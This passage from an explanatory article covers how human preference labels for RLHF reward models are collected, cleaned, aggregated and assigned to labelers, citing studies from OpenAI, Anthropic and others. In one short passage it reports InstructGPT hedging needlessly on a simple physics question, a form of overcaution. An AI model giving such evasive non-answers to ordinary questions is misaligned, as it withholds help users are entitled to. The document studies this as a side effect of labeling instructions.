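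This close match doesn't prove that labelers were right 83 percent of the time. If everyone agreed on 44 percent of pairs and guessed on the rest, two labelers would also agree 72 percent of the time, but voting would gain nothing. The observed gain from voting rules out that extreme, but not a milder mixture of easy and hard pairs. The calculation also can't detect mistakes that labelers and researchers share, because it treats the usual answer as the right one.

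Voting also requires three labels per pair. When labelers err at rate e, the better summary's expected winning margin is multiplied by 1 − 2e, and the number of labels needed to detect it grows by roughly 1/(1 − 2e)². Matching the information in one perfect label therefore takes about 2.3 single labels with a 17 percent error rate, or 1.4 majority votes with an 8 percent error rate, which require just over four labels. Labeling new pairs is the better use of a training budget if plenty are available. Voting makes more sense for a test set, where a wrong label penalizes a correct model.

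*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training reward models on existing labels from several annotators. It used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which three to five people judged each pair of chatbot responses. Models trained on the majority label matched individual annotators' choices 66.3 percent of the time on MultiPref and 68.3 percent on HelpSteer2. Models trained on every vote separately matched them 64.8 and 67.8 percent of the time. With only 500 test pairs in each dataset, these differences are too small to favor either method.

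### More labels or cleaner ones

Stiennon and colleagues found that labels that labelers had marked as confident improved the reward model more than hesitant ones did. But leaving out the hesitant labels made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out labels from the labelers who agreed least with others didn't improve it.

This is surprising because, according to Shen and colleagues, the OpenAI team estimated that doubling its dataset raised the reward model's accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. Discarding half the labels should therefore have lowered accuracy by about one point, which cleaner labels might easily have made up.

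The rule for noisy labels may explain why they didn't. Suppose 500 confident labels are right 80 percent of the time and 500 hesitant ones are right 65 percent of the time. The confident labels alone have a margin of 0.6 and are worth 500 × 0.6², or 180 perfect labels. All 1,000 have an average margin of 0.45 and are worth 1,000 × 0.45², or about 203. If the hesitant labels were right only 60 percent of the time, the total would fall to 160, and dropping them would be better.

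Low-confidence labels also tend to come from pairs of similar summaries, and a reward model needs to be trained on such pairs because it will later have to compare similar summaries by the same model. OpenAI had already dismissed the worst labelers, so few of those who remained may have done work bad enough to discard.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same OpenAI data to study label quality while holding the amount of data fixed, with four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One contained the pairs with the highest agreement, such as two summaries of a post about dating a married man, where all 22 votes went to the same summary. Another contained the pairs with the lowest agreement, such as two summaries of a post about a road trip, which received 11 votes each. The third deliberately mixed agreement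 levels, and the fourth was a random sample.

They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and compared its scores with the SummEval experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows the Kendall correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
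| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The set with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst, which makes sense because the winner of an 11–11 vote is arbitrary. The mixture did best on coherence and relevance, and the highest-agreement set did best on consistency. Gooding and Mansoor emphasize the benefits of the mixture, which also gave the highest accuracy on 1,267 held-out comparisons. Those comparisons were a random sample, so they resembled the mixed and random training sets more than the other two. But the random training set has the highest average correlation in the table, at 0.63, compared with 0.57 for both the mixture and the highest-agreement set.

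High agreement usually means that one summary is obviously better, and a model can learn to recognize obvious differences from superficial clues. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that a reward model trained only on the pairs with the strongest preferences in chatbot data quickly fitted them and learned surface patterns.

Filtering has worked better on general chatbot data. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four collections of comparisons. They trained language models directly on the cleaned data, without a separate reward model, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward models. The most consistent method used six existing reward models to check each pair, and either removed the pair or reversed its label if more than half of them ranked the two responses the opposite way. Yeh and Li evaluated the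 trained models by scoring their responses with another reward model.

| Collection | No cleaning | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs helped on all four collections, while reversing labels usually hurt. Yeh and Li inspected 50 of the disputed pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Neither response to such a prompt is worth learning from, so reversing the label doesn't help. OpenAI had already selected its Reddit posts carefully, which may be why filtering helped less on that collection.

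Reversing labels also introduces new mistakes. When *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested two older reward models as filters, people agreed with only 57 percent of one model's reversals and 61 percent of the other's. A filter made of reward models also favors labels that match those models' biases, and another reward model may score those labels highly because it shares the biases.

Researchers can also keep every label but change how strongly the reward model responds to it. The ordinary loss pushes hardest on pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the label, and these include many of the mistakes. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* replaces it with

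loss = −log [(e^d + a) / (e^d + 1)]

where d is the score of the labeled winner minus that of the loser, and a is the estimated share of wrong labels divided by the share of correct ones. With a fifth of labels wrong, a is 0.25. If the model scores the labeled winner 5 points below the loser, the ordinary loss pushes with a strength of 0.99 and the new one with only 0.02.

On the Reddit summaries with 40 percent of labels reversed, this raised the Llama model's win rate from 69.1 to 77.5 percent. But it could also make the model ignore a careful labeler. If a reward model has learned to give high scores to fluent summaries, a label that correctly rejects one for containing a false statement looks like a mistake.

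Methods designed to handle random labeling mistakes can fail when the mistakes follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels according to length, so that shorter responses seemed better. When at least 20 percent of the labels were reversed, one method built to resist noise did worse than ordinary training.

### Estimating each labeler's reliability

A majority vote gives careless and careful labelers equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to weight them differently without knowing the correct answers. Their method estimates how often each labeler gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. These estimates can capture habits, such as declaring a tie too often, as well as overall accuracy.

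The procedure starts with a rough guess at the correct answers, such as the majority votes. It estimates each labeler's table by comparing their labels with these answers, then uses the tables to make a better guess at the answers. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose labeler 1 is right 90 percent of the time and labelers 2 and 3 are each right 60 percent of the time. Labeler 1 chooses summary A, and the other two choose summary B. If A and B are equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favor of A are

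(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

The method picks A with 80 percent confidence, although B won the vote.

Weighting labels by each labeler's estimated reliability can also make a shared bias worse. If two of three labelers like copied text and the third doesn't, the majority vote usually favors copying, so the method rates the third labeler as unreliable and gives that person's labels less weight. The method also needs labelers to judge many of the same pairs, but OpenAI gave most pairs to only one person.

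Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this approach to MultiPref, whose labels came from 227 people. They estimated the correct label for each pair and dropped the pairs they estimated to be ties. They also gave a pair more weight in training if reliable annotators agreed on it. The table shows how often a Llama model trained on each version of the data beat older versions of GPT-4 on two tests.

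| Training labels | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Simple vote, least confident pairs removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Estimated labels | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Estimated labels, weighted by agreement | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The gains are modest, and it is unclear how much comes from identifying reliable annotators. The method treated 29 percent of pairs as ties, versus 12 percent under the simple vote, so it also removed many more disputed pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list in place of the annotator's identity. The method still usually helped there, which suggests that removing or downweighting disputed pairs may account for much of the benefit.

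### When a split vote is not a mistake

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each pair has one correct answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that this often isn't true of preferences. On 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a strong preference. The researchers examined 50 of these pairs from each collection and allowed each disagreement to have several causes. Differences in length or detail contributed to 38 percent of the sampled MultiPref disagreements and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 ones, while errors in the responses contributed to only 14 and 24 percent.

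An ordinary reward model can't represent such a disagreement. If it gives two summaries equal scores, it predicts an even vote, whether all the labelers are indifferent or half strongly prefer one summary and half the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict each response's average score and how much people's scores would vary around it.

In their scheme, a person whose scores for two responses differ by less than 0.5 calls them a tie, and one whose scores differ by 1.5 or more has a strong preference. Suppose the two responses have the same average score across people. If the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90 percent of people will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, 20 percent will, and 45 percent will have a strong preference, divided evenly between the two responses.

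The new model predicted individual choices about as well as an ordinary one and was better at recognizing disputed pairs. Given one strongly disputed pair and one other pair from MultiPref, it would pick out the disputed one 62 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the ordinary model and 50 percent for guessing. That is not very reliable, but developers could use such a model to find pairs that need more labels or a deliberate policy.

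Not every split vote reflects real differences in taste, though. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions on which they have no stable opinion. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from data about harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Filtering can therefore change what a reward model learns to reward, as well as how noisy its labels are.

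Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be more stable when one response is clearly better, as in many pairs of summaries. For closer pairs, they suggest asking the same person again in a later session, which helps separate real differences in taste from noise.

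## How labelers have been chosen for preference data since 2021

After its 2020 project, OpenAI continued to use small teams of trained labelers, first for summaries of whole books and then for all kinds of requests. Anthropic let crowdworkers rely mostly on their own judgment. More recently, developers have paid lawyers, doctors and other professionals to judge answers that general labelers may be unable to check.

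### Judging the summary of an unread book

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize novels, using many of the same labelers as the 2020 project. They kept the hourly pay and the long training. They also often had a second labeler give detailed feedback on the first labeler's work, and the first could reply.

Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book, so it was impractical to have them read one for every judgment. The researchers instead split each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. At each step, labelers compared the new summary only with the text it directly summarized, which was a set of earlier summaries at every level above the lowest.

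The drawback is that labelers can't see mistakes from earlier steps. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, but the model described it as a marriage proposal. A labeler judging the summary built from that one would have to accept the proposal as fact. Labelers also agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Wu and colleagues saw the appeal of letting labelers consult the book, but their models could only read short texts, and the change would have made the labelers' task harder.

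Wu and colleagues had two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and evaluate the models' summaries of the whole book. The labelers agreed on the relative quality of the summaries nearly 80 percent of the time. The summaries came from models of two sizes trained in three ways, so many of the comparisons were probably easy. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step, which the researchers attribute to accumulated errors.

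The researchers also changed how labelers judged length, because the 2020 labelers had favored longer summaries. They asked labelers to consider how well each summary used its length, for example whether a 100-token summary used its 100 tokens better than a 200-token summary used its 200. They report that length then had no significant effect on quality. This suggests that a clear instruction can reduce a known bias, though the project also limited summary length.

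### InstructGPT's screening test

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained mainly on its customers' requests. Only about 4 percent of the requests were for summaries. Some concerned sensitive subjects, so the researchers wanted labelers who could recognize harmful content and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups.

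Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote responses to delicate requests. The researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written responses. They couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. They hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI, keeping the team small to communicate closely with each person.

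These labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same companies, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, and they agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time. There is no sign here that screening raised agreement, though the comparison doesn't show that screening lowered it, because the two groups may have judged different answers.

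The researchers used the second group to check whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of the people who trained it. Its members preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the training labelers did. The researchers also divided the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6 percent of the new labelers' choices, compared with 72.4 percent for labelers whose choices they had trained on. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to other contractors, but contractors from the same companies may share preferences that customers don't.

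### Anthropic's looser instructions

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers talk with Anthropic's models and choose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. Workers whose task was to provoke bad behavior chose the more harmful response instead. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, because they wanted to test a training method rather than prescribe values. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

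The researchers selected workers by reading samples of their conversations, assuming that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also be good judges. The regular group had about 30 people, roughly half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. The researchers gave them some guidance by talking with them daily on Slack and discussing difficult cases.

Anthropic had difficulty checking its workers against an answer key because every conversation was different. It tried having workers review one another's choices, but those who discussed harder subjects often got lower agreement scores, so dismissing people with low scores could have removed some of the most useful conversations.

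On a sample of about 320 comparisons, workers and researchers agreed about 63 percent of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.26, compared with 0.54 between OpenAI's labelers and researchers in 2020 on pairs of summaries written by the smaller imitation model. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward models also did worse on it than on the full test set.

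If the workers' mistakes were random, more data could make up for them. If the researchers' choices are taken as correct, the earlier rule for noisy labels implies that it takes just over four labels with 63 percent agreement to match one with 77 percent, the uncorrected figure for OpenAI. Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons, two and a half times as many as OpenAI in 2020, though the tasks are too different for an exact calculation. The largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' did, which is consistent with some of the workers' mistakes averaging out.

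More data doesn't help if workers share a preference for answers that only sound right. The detailed instructions told workers to check facts and never reward a false statement, but the researchers didn't expect them to check much. Workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

The reward models had a similar weakness. In one test, a person asked how US presidential elections work. In one response, the writer admitted not knowing and suggested Google. In the other, the writer gave a confident explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward models scored the confident response much higher. People wrote both responses, so the text may have been unlike anything in the training data. Still, Bai and colleagues warn that people giving feedback stop penalizing errors once the errors are subtle enough.

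### Fluent answers with false claims

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether people notice obvious errors. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length and adding factual or language errors, then edited the answers by hand. One answer with major errors recommended coping with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practicing "Floga", a mix of flute-playing and yoga.

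On Mechanical Turk, 377 crowdworkers made all 5,280 comparisons. Each lived in the United States, had completed over 5,000 tasks and had a success rate of at least 99 percent. Twenty "experts" judged 200 of the comparisons. They had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions.

The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that puts the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. If one version's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected score against it, counting a tie as half a win, is

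expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d / 400))

| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical errors only, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Crowdworkers took off 121 points for halving the length of a correct answer but only 66 for adding several major errors. Experts took off 133 points for the shorter length and 270 for the errors. Based on these ratings, the long answer with major errors would score 58 percent against the short correct one among crowdworkers, but 31 percent among experts.

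The experts' ratings are less certain because each version appeared in an average of only about 33 of their comparisons. Their 270-point penalty for major errors is probably too large to be due to chance, but their 137-point preference for the short correct answer over the long wrong one could be partly chance.

Asking about accuracy separately didn't help the crowdworkers. When both answers were short, they rated the accuracy of the correct one at 963 and of the one with major errors at 955. The experts rated them 1040 and 787. The paper has a section titled "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!"

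The questions didn't require specialist knowledge, so the study doesn't show that such knowledge made the difference. The experts may have been more careful or had more time. They took about two minutes per comparison, whereas crowdworkers only had to wait 20 seconds before submitting an answer. Whatever the reason, a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' choices would have rewarded adding 50 words more than avoiding several major errors.

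### Who supplies the judgments now

Developers now pay for professional knowledge as well as careful reading. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that companies such as Mercor find doctors, lawyers and engineers to teach and grade AI models, and that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), which also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been clients.

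The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. Not all of these people are established specialists. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with other full-time jobs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

Part of the work has shifted from choosing between answers to writing criteria for judging them. An article on 凤凰网 describes a former marketing writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who got a job through Mercor after an AI interviewed her. She and several hundred others wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

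Such a list resembles the content units in the Pyramid method, because it sets out what matters before anyone grades a new answer. If only one professional writes the list, it has the same weakness as a single reference summary.

Katya didn't know which company's model she was training or what the project was for. After that project was canceled, Mercor offered her work judging chatbot conversations, with an online introduction 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Her experience may not be typical, but it was very different from OpenAI's earlier projects, in which researchers and labelers were in contact for weeks. Labelers with a professional background still need training in how to apply a particular standard.

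Some research teams still put a lot of work into calibration. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, used 29 full-time annotators with bachelor's degrees and assigned them questions according to their expertise and past performance. Two people judged each item separately and had to reach 90 percent agreement. They settled disagreements by consulting the guidelines rather than their personal judgment, and referred the hardest cases to the developers.

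For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for text and images, researchers recruited experts through the data company Surge AI at $250 an hour. Agreement was low at first but improved when the researchers told the experts to focus on major errors and omissions.

Users and AI models can also supply judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2024 paper that shares its main title with the book mentioned earlier, says OpenAI's users in 193 countries could give feedback. This doesn't show how much of it OpenAI used for training, and users who choose to respond may not be typical.

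In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a language model wrote guidance for human annotators, who under the full procedure could also consult search engines and other language models. The researchers intended the labels to combine human and machine judgment, whereas crowdworkers who secretly use a chatbot undermine a study of human preferences.

The news reports show that AI companies are hiring specialists, but not what share of their preference data comes from specialists, general contractors, users or models. High pay also doesn't prove that specialists' labels produce better reward models, though *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) gives a reason to expect that they do. The paper argues that existing automatic judges often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human labels can improve those judges further. But that argument applies only to questions with a correct answer, and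 a model can't be more accurate than readers about which of two accurate summaries they prefer.

None of these projects measured the gain from using experts by training one reward model on experts' labels and another on general labelers' labels for the same answers. The closest comparison, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested the effect of guidance. Labels improved a reward model by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, and by 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and a description of each task. The same people made both sets of labels, so expertise can't explain the difference. However, the sets covered different conversations, which alone could have shifted the results by up to 0.6 points, so the benefit of guidance may be smaller than it looks.

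### Whose standard labelers should apply

The choice of labelers also affects whose opinions a model learns. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) writes that labelers can extend the developers' own judgment, provide evidence about facts, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. Coyne argues that developers should collect, check and combine labels differently for each role.

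Suppose the developers like a summary of the Eastfield story, but a labeler rejects it. If the labelers' job is to apply the developers' standard, this labeler may need more training. If their job is to provide evidence, someone should check the summary against the article. If they represent the public, the rejection counts as one person's vote, and dismissing the labeler for it would make the group less representative.

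OpenAI's screening tests and the guidelines in *Cheems* are mostly meant to make labelers judge as the developers would. This makes judgments more consistent and lets developers correct people who misunderstand the task. But labelers who follow instructions well also pass on the developers' mistakes. For example, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged too much partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

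Developers' priorities can also change. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a labeler who followed both sets of instructions could make opposite choices about the same pair of answers.

The case for expert labelers is strongest when an answer can contain errors that most people would miss. An engineer could tell whether a summary misdescribes the cracks in the Eastfield pool's roof, but engineering knowledge doesn't help decide whether the summary should mention the children who learned to swim there.

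Stiennon and colleagues doubted that researchers' labels should be the standard for questions on which people disagree, so they advised including affected groups among the labelers. InstructGPT's labelers were far from representative of the public. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and about three quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that their labelers, researchers or customers were the right source of preferences.

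*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, describes projects that keep only labelers who agree closely with experts. If everyone has to pass the same agreement test, a more diverse team won't necessarily produce more diverse labels. The review also notes that language models in use tend to reflect Western views, a bias that such a test could preserve.

Bai and colleagues suggest that an independent organization with legal, ethical and cultural expertise create a shared set of preference data and involve a wider range of people in its decisions. This would move control away from companies with a financial interest in the result, but the organization would still have to decide whom to include and how much weight to give them. Ouyang and colleagues note that no single model can satisfy everyone. They suggest training models that can adapt to different groups, and giving a minority group's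 labels more weight when a text particularly affects that group.

Choosing labelers who represent the public also doesn't solve the problem that Wu and Aji found, because if most people overlook a false claim, most of those labelers will too.

Coyne recommends dividing the judgment into separate qualities and choosing the most suitable role for each. For summaries, specialists could check accuracy, intended readers could judge coverage, and developers could set the style. If a reward model produces a single score, someone would still have to decide how to combine these judgments, including how much missing information is as bad as one false statement, which neither the specialists nor the readers would have judged.
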